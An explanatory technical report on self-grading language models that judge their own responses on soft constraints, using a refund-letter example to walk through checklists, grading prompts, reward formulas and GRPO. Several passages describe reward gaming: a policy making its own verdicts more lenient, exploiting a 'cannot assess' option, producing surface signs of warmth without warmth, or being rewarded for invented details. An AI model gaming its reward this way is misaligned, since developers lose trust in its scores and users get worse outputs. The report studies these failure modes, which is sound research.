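# Language models that grade their own answers on tone, theme and other soft constraints during training

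## Soft constraints and why a model is asked to grade itself

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it produces a likely continuation, which often doesn't do what a person asked. Instruction-tuning is further training that teaches the model to carry out requests. Developers collect instructions together with good responses, or with scores for the quality of responses, and use them to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). When the training uses scores, researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score its reward, two terms borrowed from reinforcement learning.

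Most requests come with conditions, and a short program can check some of them. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call these hard constraints in *Step-by-Step Mastery* and give the example of a required data format, which a few lines of Python can confirm. Soft constraints depend on meaning, so checking them takes judgement. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Replay Failures as Successes*, separating length and format from style and coherence.

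Ren and colleagues sort soft constraints into three types. Content constraints govern what the response covers, such as an instruction to keep to one narrow subtopic. Situation constraints set a background the response must fit, such as speaking as a particular character. Style constraints govern the manner of expression, such as a humorous tone. The types overlap. Their paper puts language complexity under style in its definitions but under content in one of the prompts used to generate constraints. That prompt also lists output length, which a program can count. For training, the type of constraint matters less than whether code can check it.

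From here on, this report uses one example: "Write a letter of under 150 words refusing a refund, in a warm tone, on the theme of a long friendship, for a reader aged ten." The task is to refuse the refund, and the prompt adds four constraints. The word limit is hard, and the other three are soft. The warm tone is a constraint on style and the theme is a constraint on content. The reader's age is mostly a constraint on style, because the language has to be simple enough for a ten-year-old.

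### What code can check

Rules written in code are poor checks of soft constraints such as theme, reading level and warmth. A program that tests for a friendship theme by counting the word "friend" would pass a letter that opens "Dear friend" and then contains only a returns policy. Readability formulas measure the length of words and sentences, so they can miss an idea that is too hard for a ten-year-old but expressed in short words. A list of warm words can't separate a kind refusal from a smarmy one.

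*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well code can check whether a response follows an instruction. Each test item held an instruction and two responses, and the checker had to pick the response that followed the instruction better. Automatically written code picked correctly 60.6% of the time when the worse response broke only hard constraints, and 13.2% of the time when it broke only soft ones. Random guessing would score 50%, so ties presumably counted as misses. QwQ-32B, an open language model built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 31.5% on hard constraints and 48.1% on soft ones. Although 48.1% is low, no method in the comparison did better on soft constraints.

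Peng and colleagues also tested whether rewarding only the hard constraints would be enough, using training data in which about 78% of the constraints were soft. Their starting model scored 63% on CFBench, a benchmark with a wide range of constraint types. Its score rose to 72% after training with code for the hard constraints and QwQ-32B for the soft ones, but fell to 59% after training with the code alone. The evidence is limited to one benchmark and one starting model, but it suggests that leaving soft constraints out of the reward can make a model worse.

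### What the other rewards cost

So the reward for a warm tone has to come from something that can read the response. People are the obvious choice for a small evaluation, but training needs a grade for every new response. One training step in Peng and colleagues' main run used 32 instructions with 16 responses each, which meant grading 512 responses before the weights could change.

The usual way around this is to have people label a sample of responses and then train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate their preferences. *DeepSeek-V4*, the 2026 technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, says that this method requires extensive human annotation. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues add that human ability may limit what a reward model can teach, and that a reward model with frozen weights cannot improve while the policy trains.

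Developers can also train a reward model without human labels. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each instruction with and without a given constraint, then used the two answers as examples of meeting and missing the constraint. They still used code to check the hard constraints. This method takes few resources, but developers must build, test and run a second model. Peng and colleagues used more resources to train a small grader, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 130,000 examples with verdicts from QwQ-32B.

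Alternatively, one can skip the extra training and use a stronger model as the grader, the model that decides whether a response meets a requirement (also called a judge, verifier or critic). Zhang and colleagues did this for their soft constraints with DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model than any they trained. The drawback is the computing required. With QwQ-32B as grader, Peng and colleagues used eight H800 processors for grading alone, and each batch of rewards still took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. Their small grader needed one processor and 120 seconds. Ren, He and colleagues add that the strongest models are often proprietary, and that a grader's limits can hold back the model that learns from it.

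### The case for self-grading

In self-grading, the policy uses its current weights both to write responses and to judge whether they meet the constraints, without a second model. An external grader is a different model, while a frozen grader keeps the same weights throughout training, even if it began as a copy of the policy.

The simplest argument for self-grading is that it removes the need to run a second model. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B to answer medical questions against lists of requirements written by physicians. Each response had about 11 requirements to meet, and each training step covered 32 questions with four responses apiece, so a step needed about 1,400 verdicts. At first a separate frozen model did the grading, on as many processors as the training itself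 used, and grading took 70–80% of the time in each step. When the model being trained took over the grading, the time per step fell by up to 30% on the same number of processors. The saving was smaller than grading's share of the time because the model still had to produce all the verdicts.

A second argument is that a model can grade itself even when no stronger grader is available, as Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft-SVeRL*. This is the normal position of a laboratory training the best model it has. In their experiments, which used constraints that code can check, self-grading still depended partly on outside help. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the list of requirements for each instruction, and the full version of their method also relies on a stock of examples with known correct verdicts.

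The most ambitious argument for self-grading is that the grader might improve along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, built their January 2024 proposal around this idea, and reported that both instruction following and the quality of the model's own rewards rose during training. Later evidence is more modest. Ye and colleagues scored their model's verdicts against those of physicians before and after reinforcement learning with the frozen grader, and the score went from 0.670 to 0.675. Grading ability had held steady, which was enough to persuade them to let the policy grade itself, and it did not decline in that run either.

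*J-Zero* (2026) offers stronger support for a grader that keeps learning. Its grader adapts while the policy trains, and the gains continued for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with got worse after two. Some tasks had checkable answers and others didn't. But the grader learns from pairs of responses whose ranking is known in advance from how each was produced, and its own scores aren't used to train it. The result therefore supports training the grader on outside information, but doesn't show whether a grader can improve by learning only from its own scores.

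Self-grading has also moved beyond small experiments. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades responses against written requirements. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's grading directly, alongside its writing. According to the paper, this approach needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

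### Once round the loop

For the refund letter, a language model or a person turns the instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each of which is one criterion. Is the letter under 150 words? Is the tone warm? Is the theme a long friendship? Could a ten-year-old follow it? A careful checklist would also include whether the letter refuses the refund, since a charming letter that grants it fails the task, but these four questions are enough to show how the method works. Dash and colleagues prepared their checklists before training and kept them fixed throughout.

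Next, the policy writes several letters for the same instruction. They differ because it chooses each word partly at random. One might be tender but far too long, and another brief but stiff.

The model then grades the letters using the same weights. Its grading prompt contains the instruction, one of the letters and a criterion, and it gives a verdict of yes or no. The wording of this prompt matters a good deal. A program can check the word limit instead, and probably should, judging by Peng and colleagues' figures. The verdicts on a letter are combined into its reward, which in the simplest scheme is the share of criteria met. A short, warm letter about friendship that contains the phrase "notwithstanding our statutory obligations" would fail only the criterion about a ten-year-old reader and receive a reward of three quarters.

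In the last step, training changes the weights so that letters like the high-scoring ones become more likely and letters like the low-scoring ones become less likely. The updated model then both writes and grades the letters for the next instruction.

Most of the updates in this literature use one of two training methods. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. In a self-grading setup, the grades given by the model being trained determine which response is preferred.

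Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each a reward. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and scales the difference by how spread out the group's rewards are. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. A letter that earns three quarters of the full reward therefore becomes more likely if the other letters in its group are poor, but less likely if they are perfect.

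The main worry about self-grading is that training changes the grader along with the policy. With a separate, fixed grader, the policy can raise its reward only by writing what that grader already scores highly. When the two share weights, as Dash and colleagues explain, an update can also raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient, and if nothing prevents this, the model may drift towards approving everything. Even without that drift, mistakes compound. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that training reinforces the errors a self-grading model fails to notice. If the policy wrongly passes a letter that would baffle a ten-year-old, the update makes such letters more likely, and the next one is judged by weights that the first mistake helped to set.

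## How the grading prompt is written

The loop uses two prompts, one that generates the checklist and one that gives the checklist questions to the grader. The wording of both matters because the reward depends on the grader's answers. For example, if the original instruction calls for a "warm" refund letter but the checklist question is whether the letter is "friendly", the policy will learn to write letters that the grader rates as friendly, even if the person who wrote the instruction meant something else by "warm".

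### From instruction to checklist

Dash and colleagues give their checklist writer, DeepSeek-R1, an instruction and ask it for an exhaustive list of yes-or-no questions that would establish whether a response is completely correct. The list should allow for edge cases but leave out any question that isn't absolutely essential, even if a "yes" would probably indicate a better response. The model must order the questions from most to least important and output only a numbered list, so that a program can split it into separate criteria. Most lists had five to eight questions, and a few were much longer.

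One line of the prompt is best read as meaning that a response is correct if and only if it passes every question. Taken literally, the line requires a "yes" to each question if and only if the whole response is correct. That can't hold for a question about a word limit, because a response can meet the limit and still fail another constraint.

A checklist can still go wrong when one question combines two demands. Dash and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", where a single question covers both Paris and the bullet points. For the refund letter, such a question would be "Is the letter warm and easy for a ten-year-old to follow?", and a warm but difficult letter would get the same verdict as a cold and difficult one. A checklist can also split a demand too finely. If the reward is the share of criteria met,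 separate questions about the warmth of the greeting, the refusal and the sign-off would count tone three times and the word limit once.

Sometimes the list includes a requirement that isn't in the instruction. The paper's example for the Paris instruction is "Is the response engaging?" For the refund letter, an added question about store credit would teach the policy to offer credit that the sender never meant to give. The list can also omit a requirement. None of the refund letter's four questions covers the refusal itself.

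The instructions in those experiments had constraints that code can check, so it was fairly clear what was essential. This is less clear in open-ended writing. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models on long-form writing such as stories and reports, and took nearly the opposite approach to what a checklist should include. When an instruction is broad, the *ACE-RL* prompt tells the checklist writer, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to add questions about what a good response would contain, even if the user never asked for it. The prompt suggests two to eight questions, each on a single aspect, and the lists averaged about five and a half.

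One of their published checklists is for grading responses to a user who wanted to explore a fictional theocracy, where everyone wears a collar from birth as a sign that the "god king" owns them, and who said not to write a story yet. One of its five questions is whether the response offers insight into broader tensions such as freedom against security, which the user hadn't requested but might well welcome. None is about whether the response held off from writing a story, though the user had asked for that. The essential-only rule would remove the question about freedom and security, but it would also leave very little to grade when the instruction is this open. The stricter rule suits the refund letter better because the letter's conditions are spelled out.

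Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, give every question an importance score, with 100 for something critical to the response's validity and 25 for a preference. An unrequested question about engagement can then stay on the list with little weight. They took their training instructions from real conversations with a chatbot and added constraints, including some on style.

Kim and colleagues also want every question worded so that "yes" is the good answer, such as "Does the response avoid the passive voice?" rather than "Does the response use the passive voice?" This keeps the scoring simple, but a grader that answers yes to everything gives every response full marks. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading text against checklists, also allows negative criteria. These describe an error and subtract points when the grader finds it, so answering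 yes to them lowers the score.

### Three ways to ask

The grading prompt can be very short. Dash and colleagues show the grader the instruction, one response and one question from the checklist, and tell it to output only "yes" or "no". They don't provide a reference answer, a second response for comparison or a definition of a pass. The prompt describes the response as the work of "an AI Assistant", so a model grading its own response is not explicitly told that it wrote the text.

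Zhang and colleagues add a strict standard for passing, while Chen and colleagues replace yes and no with three levels and ask for reasons.

| | Bare prompt (Dash) | Strict prompt (Zhang) | Three-level prompt (Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible verdicts | Yes, no | Yes, no | Fully met, partially met, not met |
| Criteria per call | One | One | The whole checklist |
| Reasons in the answer | None | None | An analysis that cites the response, before each rating |
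| Grader | GPT-OSS-20B or 120B (external); the policy, Command R7B, in self-grading runs | DeepSeek-V3.1 (external) | Qwen3-8B; in one run, Qwen3-4B for a Qwen3-4B policy |
| Task | Constraints that code can check | Mixed constraints, with this prompt for the soft ones only | Long-form writing |

Under the strict prompt, the grader should answer "yes" only if the response satisfies the criterion entirely, and "no" if there is even a minor inaccuracy. If the criterion is that every sentence uses the second person, the response fails if even one sentence doesn't. A response also fails if it gives the grader nothing to judge, for example, if the criterion concerns the second sentence and the response has only one.

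Strictness is useful in training because the policy learns to imitate every response that is wrongly accepted. But both of the prompt's examples are about grammar, which is easier to judge sentence by sentence than tone is. In a letter refusing a refund, the refusal will probably be the least warm sentence, so a grader that applied the rule to each sentence might fail every honest letter. Judging the letter as a whole would be more sensible, but the prompt doesn't specify which to do. Zhang and colleagues also wrote these rules for an external grader far larger than their policies, and a small model grading itself may not apply them as reliably.

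The three-level prompt gives half a mark for a near miss, but it is less clear where the middle level begins. In the main text of their paper, Chen and colleagues say that "partially met" covers a response with minor errors. The prompt itself describes such a response as having "significant areas for improvement", and keeps the top level for responses that satisfy the criterion "completely and excellently". Suppose the refund letter is kind throughout except for one stiff phrase. Under the strict prompt, the grader would probably answer "no". Under the three-level prompt, the letter falls between two descriptions and could earn full marks or half. Under the bare prompt, the result depends entirely on how the grader interprets warmth.

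Some graders use finer scales. Kim and colleagues' external grader, Qwen3-8B, scores each criterion from 0 to 100, with a description and a sample answer at every 25 points. Yuan and colleagues used a five-point scale for the whole response.

A grader may also need a way to report that it cannot judge a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch provide a "cannot assess" verdict for cases such as garbled text or a missing attachment, and by default they leave that criterion out of the score. This is reasonable for evaluating a finished system. In training, however, the policy could exploit this, because a response too muddled to assess would lose no points on that criterion. The strict prompt prevents this by counting such cases as failures.

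### One question at a time, or the whole list

Grading the whole checklist in one call takes less compute. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each instruction, with about five and a half criteria each, so grading each criterion separately would have taken roughly 175 calls per instruction instead of 32. Compute would grow less than the number of calls, since the calls for each response share the same instruction and response, and a server can store its processing of the shared text for reuse. Rao and Callison-Burch rely on such caching, and on running calls in parallel, to make separate grading practical.

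One reason to grade each quality in a separate call is that a grader considering several together tends to mix them up. A related problem is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences the ratings of others. For example, a refund letter with a charming tone might be rated too generously on whether a ten-year-old could follow it. Grading everything in one call can add to this effect because a language model's earlier ratings are part of its input when it writes the next one, so praise for the tone can influence the rating for reading level.

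Separate calls don't remove the problem, because the grader still reads the full letter and usually the full instruction. The prompts therefore often include a warning. For example, Zhang and colleagues tell the grader to judge only the given criterion and disregard the instruction's other requirements.

Kim and colleagues make the same point with an example in their grading prompt. The instruction asks for a meat substitute, with an explanation that is both factually detailed and funny. A sample answer that isn't funny still scores 100 on factual detail. But the prompt also defines a score of 100 as a response that balances all relevant aspects of the instruction, which could lead a grader to mix the criteria that the example keeps separate. A policy grading itself with this prompt would have to work out whether to follow the example or the definition.

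The grading prompt can use a checklist or ask for a single verdict on the whole response. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, the checklist helped training when the grader was weaker, but made little difference on checkable constraints when the grader was stronger.

### Verdict first or reasons first

A language model writes its answer from left to right, and each word depends on what comes before it, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't change it. The default prompt in *Autorubric* puts the verdict first, followed by one or two sentences citing evidence from the text. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and no substitute for human review.

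Chen and colleagues require the grader to discuss each criterion with reference to particular parts of the response before it gives a rating, so that the rating can depend on the discussion. Kim and colleagues likewise ask for up to 100 words of justification before the score. Besides any effect on accuracy, developers can check the justification. For example, if the grader justifies "fully met" by quoting an affectionate sentence from a letter, a program can at least confirm that the letter contains that sentence.

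The prompt alone doesn't show how much a grader reasons, because many recent models can write out a long line of thought before their visible answer. Dash and colleagues allowed only one word in the answer, but they set thinking to the maximum, up to about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), for external graders that supported it. Zhang and colleagues used a similar prompt but ran DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking switched off, so the verdict was the first thing it wrote.

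Rao and Callison-Burch say the evidence that reasoning improves grading is mixed, and they treat reasoning as a setting to tune for each grader. It also adds considerable computation when a model grades itself during training, because the model has to write the reasoning for every verdict as well as the responses.

### What the grader can know

Some criteria can't be graded with any prompt, because the text the grader reads doesn't contain the information needed to judge them. Kim and colleagues call a criterion self-verifiable if someone could tell from the instruction and the response alone, with no outside knowledge, whether the response complies. Whether a cited paper exists or a historical date is right can't be checked this way.

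The self-verifiability test matters to Kim and colleagues because their method adds new constraints during training. A separate model, the tutor, compares two of the policy's responses to an instruction. If both are excellent and nearly interchangeable, it adds a constraint to make the task harder, along with criteria for grading it. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash check a sample of these additions. With Qwen3-8B as tutor, 90.7% passed the test according to GPT-5-mini and 93.6% according to Gemini-3.5-Flash. With the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 97.1% and 100%. The checkers also rated whether each constraint was compatible with the earlier ones, factually grounded and true to the user's intent. Self-verifiability was the weakest of the four qualities for the Qwen tutors, though at least nine in ten of their constraints passed.

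One of the paper's examples shows how a doubtful constraint can get through. The instruction asks for a friendly email telling an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note for absences of more than two days. The tutor adds a constraint that the email must give the specific name of this policy, which the instruction never states. One response uses a bracketed placeholder for the name, and Kim and colleagues count this as meeting the constraint. An invented name would presumably have passed too, because the grader can check whether the email contains a name but not whether the name is correct. The criterion may therefore reward making one up.

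The refund letter's criteria work better. The grader can judge length, tone and theme from the letter itself. Reading level is less straightforward because judging it takes some knowledge of what ten-year-olds understand, but the grader doesn't have to look anything up. Asking whether the writer and the reader really are old friends would fail, since any shared holidays the letter mentions could be invented.

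A criterion can be hard to apply even when everything needed to judge it is on the page. For example, two careful readers can disagree on the answer to "Is the tone warm?"

### Sharpening "warm tone"

The usual remedy for a vague criterion is to replace the judgement with something observable. Rao and Callison-Burch take this advice from educational testing, where the levels of a marking scheme should describe behaviour instead of using words of praise. For example, "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" would replace "demonstrates excellent research", which is open to interpretation.

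They also have some evidence that the kind of question affects agreement. Two external graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, assessed research reports written by AI systems. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing items or depth of treatment. Depth can't be counted, so the result only partly supports the advice. Assessing research reports is also very different from judging the tone of a letter.

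For the refund letter, the vague criterion is "Is the tone of the letter warm?" A sharper one could name three signs of warmth: a greeting by name, some recognition of the reader's disappointment, and a friendly ending. As three separate questions these would give tone three times the weight of the word limit, so it may be better to break the rule against bundling and require all three for a single "yes". The grading prompt might then read:

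> Below are an instruction and a letter written in response to it.
>
> Instruction: Write a letter of under 150 words refusing a refund, in a warm tone, on the theme of a long friendship, for a reader aged ten.
>
> Letter: (the policy's letter goes here)
>
> Question: Does the letter greet the reader by name, say that the writer understands the reader's disappointment, and end with a friendly wish or an invitation?
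>
> If any of the three is missing, answer "no". Ignore other faults in the letter. Answer only "yes" or "no".

The vague version has the shorter question in the same place and drops the sentence about the three signs. Now suppose the policy writes this:

> Dear Tom, I understand that you are disappointed. We have been friends since you were four. But you broke the net yourself and you lost the receipt, so you will not get your money back. You should have listened to me. I hope you have a nice weekend. From Anna

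The sharper criterion passes it, since all three signs are present. Few people would call it warm, and a competent grader with the vague question should say no. The disagreement can also run the other way:

> Tom! Six summers of catching crabs together, and you have never once kept a receipt. I can't give you your money back for the net. But your bucket is still on its hook by my door, and the tide is out on Saturday. Anna

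Most readers would find this letter much warmer, but it fails the sharper criterion because it never mentions Tom's disappointment. It also only implies an invitation, by mentioning the bucket and the tide. The default prompt in *Autorubric* allows context or tone to satisfy a criterion implicitly, so a grader using it might count this as an invitation, while a grader following Zhang and colleagues' strict rules might not.

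In training, the sharper question would push the policy towards Anna's first letter. The three signs are a fair guide to warmth when people write without a checklist in mind, because someone who feels warmly towards the reader tends to include them, but a policy rewarded for the signs can include them without any warmth. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that a criterion should track the quality it stands for, and that length or formality, for example, may not track helpfulness. Their example of good practice has the same weakness, since a poor piece of research can easily cite three peer-reviewed sources.

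Dash and colleagues' method assumes that a request breaks down into separate items that each pass or fail, and they say this may not hold for more subjective tasks. Judging a letter's warmth may be one such task, since warmth depends partly on how the sentences work together.

A compromise is to keep the question about warmth and offer the signs only as guidance: "Is the tone of the letter warm? A warm letter often recognises the reader's disappointment, but it can be warm without doing so, and a cold letter can do so too." This gives the grader something to look for without guaranteeing a pass to every letter that shows the signs. It also leaves the hard part of the judgement to the grader, which under self-grading is the model that wrote the letter.

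## How yes-or-no verdicts become a reward

The grader answers yes or no to each criterion, but GRPO needs one number for the whole letter. Dash and colleagues get from the answers to the number in five steps, for a checklist of K criteria:

1. The grader answers each question J times, and its answers can differ.
2. The yes-rate for a criterion is the share of those J answers that are yes.
3. The letter passes the criterion if its yes-rate reaches a threshold, τ.
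4. The score s is the number of criteria passed, divided by K.
5. The reward R is 1 if the letter passes every criterion. Otherwise R = β × s, where β is a fixed number that sets how much partial success is worth.

Dash and colleagues don't report their value for β. The example here uses β = 0.5, with J = 8 and τ = 0.75, which are settings from their self-grading runs. Suppose the grader gives one refund letter these answers:

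| Criterion | Yes answers out of 8 | Yes-rate | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 8 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Warm tone | 7 | 0.875 | Yes |
| Theme of a long friendship | 4 | 0.5 | No |
| Clear to a ten-year-old | 2 | 0.25 | No |

The letter passes two of the four criteria, so s = 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A letter that passed three would earn 0.375, and one that passed all four would earn 1. The fourth pass therefore adds 0.625, while each earlier pass adds 0.125.

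Asking the grader eight times makes the reward less sensitive to verdicts that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose the answers are independent, and the grader approves a letter that is too hard for a ten-year-old 30% of the time. If one yes is enough, the letter passes 30% of the time. If it needs at least six yeses out of eight, it passes about 1% of the time. A suitable letter that gets a yes 80% of the time still passes about 80% of the time. But repetition can't correct a consistent mistake. If the grader approves the unsuitable letter 95% of the time, asking eight times raises its chance of passing to 99%.

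The strictness of the threshold depends on J, the number of answers per criterion. With three answers, the letter needs three yeses, because two out of three falls short of 0.75. Dash and colleagues took only one answer per criterion from external graders, so the yes-rate was always 0 or 1 and the threshold had no effect.

The threshold also discards information. In the example, the grader gave the letter a 50% chance of fitting the theme and a low chance of being easy enough for a child, but both criteria count as failures.

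### Adding the code checks

A program that counts words also produces a 1 or a 0, so its result can go straight into the average. Ren and colleagues, who trained a small reward model without human labels, use this formula for a response with k constraints:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

For a hard constraint, code checks the response and sets r to 1 or 0. For a soft constraint, r is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response meets it. The reward model computes one score for "met" and one for "not met", and the softmax formula converts the two into a probability. There is no threshold, so a doubtful case gets a higher reward than a clear failure. If we used the yes-rates in the example as these probabilities, and code confirmed the length, the letter's reward would be (1 + 0.875 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.66.

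Peng and colleagues combine the checks more coarsely. Code gives one verdict on all the hard constraints together, the grader gives one verdict on all the soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two. The example letter would score 0.5, with full marks for length and none for the rest. They chose a single verdict for the soft constraints to save computation. But their instructions averaged 6.2 constraints, most of them soft, so a response could meet nearly all of the soft ones and get no credit for them.

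The word limit also makes up a quarter of the refund letter's reward under the first formula and half under the second. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general form as a weighted sum, which multiplies each criterion's score by its own weight before adding. A plain average is the case where all the weights are 1/K. Someone who thinks a cold letter is worse than one that runs to 155 words would give tone more weight than the word limit.

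Code checks are worth having even when a model could grade everything. In Peng and colleagues' test, a checker has to pick the better of two responses. Using code for the hard constraints and QwQ-32B for the soft ones gave the correct pick 58.1% of the time overall, compared with 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for QwQ-32B alone. Code's lead over QwQ-32B partly reflects how many test items depended on hard constraints, but QwQ-32B was especially poor at checking length and keywords, which required counting.

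When Ren and colleagues removed the code checks during training and let their reward model score the hard constraints too, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.2 points lower on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that code can check, and 6.9 points lower on Collie, a benchmark of constrained writing. It scored 1.7 to 2.4 points lower on three benchmarks that cover a wider range of constraints.

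### From rewards to advantages

For each letter, GRPO calculates an advantage, which is positive if the letter did better than its group's average and negative if it did worse:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Dash and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, but four are enough to show the calculation. Suppose four refund letters pass 4, 3, 2 and 2 criteria, respectively. With β = 0.5, their rewards are 1, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.25. The mean is about 0.469 and the standard deviation about 0.311, so the first letter's advantage is (1 − 0.469) / 0.311, or about +1.71. The other letters' advantages are about −0.30, −0.70 and −0.70.

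The table compares these figures with those from two other rules. One gives no partial credit (β = 0), and under the other the reward equals the share of criteria passed. Each cell shows the reward, then the advantage.

| Criteria passed | No partial credit | β = 0.5 | Plain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1; +1.73 | 1; +1.71 | 1; +1.51 |
| 3 of 4 | 0; −0.58 | 0.375; −0.30 | 0.75; +0.30 |
| 2 of 4 | 0; −0.58 | 0.25; −0.70 | 0.5; −0.90 |
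| 2 of 4 | 0; −0.58 | 0.25; −0.70 | 0.5; −0.90 |

When the reward is the plain share of criteria met, the letter that misses one criterion scores above average, so training makes it more likely. With β = 0.5, the complete letter raises the average above that letter's score, so training makes the letter with the missed criterion less likely.

If another letter that passes two criteria replaces the complete one, then without partial credit all four rewards are zero, and so are all four advantages. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, identify this as the weakness of rewarding only complete success, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which no response succeeds. With partial credit, the letter that misses one criterion is the best of the four, and its advantage is +1.73 for any β above zero, because dividing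 by the standard deviation cancels β.

That division can also magnify a mistake. In the second group, the best letter leads by a single criterion, so one wrong verdict could account for its whole lead. Yet its advantage is slightly larger than the complete letter's was in the first group. Some researchers therefore subtract the mean without dividing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) does this when training models on creative writing with a frozen copy of the policy as grader. Its version would give the best refund letter in the second group +0.09 and the complete letter in the first +0.53.

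Yamashita and colleagues compared two rewards using constraints that code can check. One gives credit only when an answer meets every constraint, and the other is the share of constraints met. A 4-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either. On the first set of instructions, it met every constraint on 56.4% of prompts when trained without partial credit and 57.1% when trained with it. On the second set, the figures were 88.3% and 89.1%. These differences are no bigger than the variation between training runs.

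The choice mattered far more for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with added constraints. When the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, partial credit raised the share of responses that met every constraint from 55.7% to 76.0%, but lowered the share with correct answers from 31.4% to 27.1%. Slightly fewer responses were correct and met every constraint. When the model reasoned first, partial credit improved all three figures.

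### One overall verdict or many small ones

A simpler design would drop the checklist and ask the grader only whether the letter follows the instruction. Dash and colleagues analyse when a checklist should give a better training signal than that single verdict.

The argument for the checklist is that averaging its verdicts reduces noise. Each verdict is 1 or 0, and for a given response it is partly random. If the probability of a yes is μ, the variance of the verdict is μ(1 − μ), which is at most 1/4. Averaging K independent verdicts reduces this limit to 1/(4K), or 1/16 for the refund letter's four criteria.

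The argument against partial credit is that it rewards incomplete responses. If the goal is complete success, the ideal reward is 1 for a letter that meets every criterion and 0 for any other. Even a perfect grader using a four-item checklist would give 0.75 to a letter that no ten-year-old could follow, provided it met the other three criteria. Asking more questions would reduce the noise in that score but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.

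The grader's accuracy determines which effect is larger. Sensitivity is the probability that the grader accepts something that should pass, and specificity is the probability that it rejects something that should fail. The overall verdict has sensitivity p and specificity q, and a verdict on one criterion has sensitivity p′ and specificity q′. The share of criteria that an incomplete response actually meets is Δ.

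The theorem of Dash and colleagues concerns the update to the weights. It measures how far the update from each kind of reward is likely to be from the update that the ideal reward would give, using the mean squared error. If the verdicts on different criteria are independent, the checklist does at least as well as the overall verdict in either of two cases:

- **The response is complete**, and p′ ≥ p. In words, the grader is at least as good at recognising that a criterion is met as at recognising that a whole response is right.
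- **The response is incomplete**, and m² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q, where m = p′Δ + (1 − q′)(1 − Δ). Here m is the average credit the checklist gives the response. It includes credit for criteria that the response meets and credit for failures that the grader misses. The condition requires the square of this credit, plus the limit on the noise, to be no greater than the overall grader's false-positive rate.

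Averaging the verdicts reduces noise less when their errors are correlated. If the halo effect makes the grader too generous about tone, theme and reading level together, averaging those three verdicts doesn't remove the shared error. Each pair of criteria with positively correlated errors adds to the variance of the average. With four equally noisy verdicts, averaging removes 75% of the error variance if the errors are uncorrelated, about 38% if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and none if they are perfectly correlated. Some correlation is likely because the same model gives all the verdicts.

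The theorem also covers only the plain average, not the reward with β. A β below 1 reduces the credit for incomplete letters, which is the problem the second condition guards against. But a mistaken "no" then lowers a complete letter's reward more. With β = 0.5, one such mistake cuts the reward from 1 to 0.375, compared with 0.75 under the plain average.

Motwani and colleagues give another reason to grade criteria separately, using the example of a grader comparing two stories. If it compares them on originality alone, its preference depends on how much more original one is than the other. If it compares them on everything at once, originality is only part of the decision, and differences in plot or style can cancel or outweigh it. An overall verdict therefore carries less information about any one quality. A "no" to the whole refund letter, for instance, wouldn't show whether it was too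 cold or too long.

Partial credit can also hide a failure, as Yamashita and colleagues found with a small programming task. The policy had to assemble a program that labels the numbers from 1 to 60, with one label for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and a third for multiples of both. Only 33 is a multiple of both, so a program that gets only that number wrong still passes 59 of the 60 checks. Partway through training with the share of checks passed as the reward, the policy's programs passed 98.07% of the checks on average, but the chance of a program labelling 33 correctly was 0.03%. Rewarding only complete success did worse still, producing a reliable policy in none of five runs, while rewarding the share of checks passed did so in one. A checklist for a letter is much shorter than 60 items, but training could similarly produce a policy whose letters meet every criterion except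 the hardest.

### Testing the analysis where the answers are known

To check the theory, Dash and colleagues needed to know when the grader was wrong. That is hard to tell for warmth, so they used constraints that code can check as a stand-in for soft ones. Their training set had 56,339 prompts, each with one or more constraints from 25 types, such as length limits, required or forbidden words, capital letters and punctuation. During training, the reward came only from a language model that graded each response against a checklist, as it would have to for a soft constraint. The researchers used code only to measure the results.

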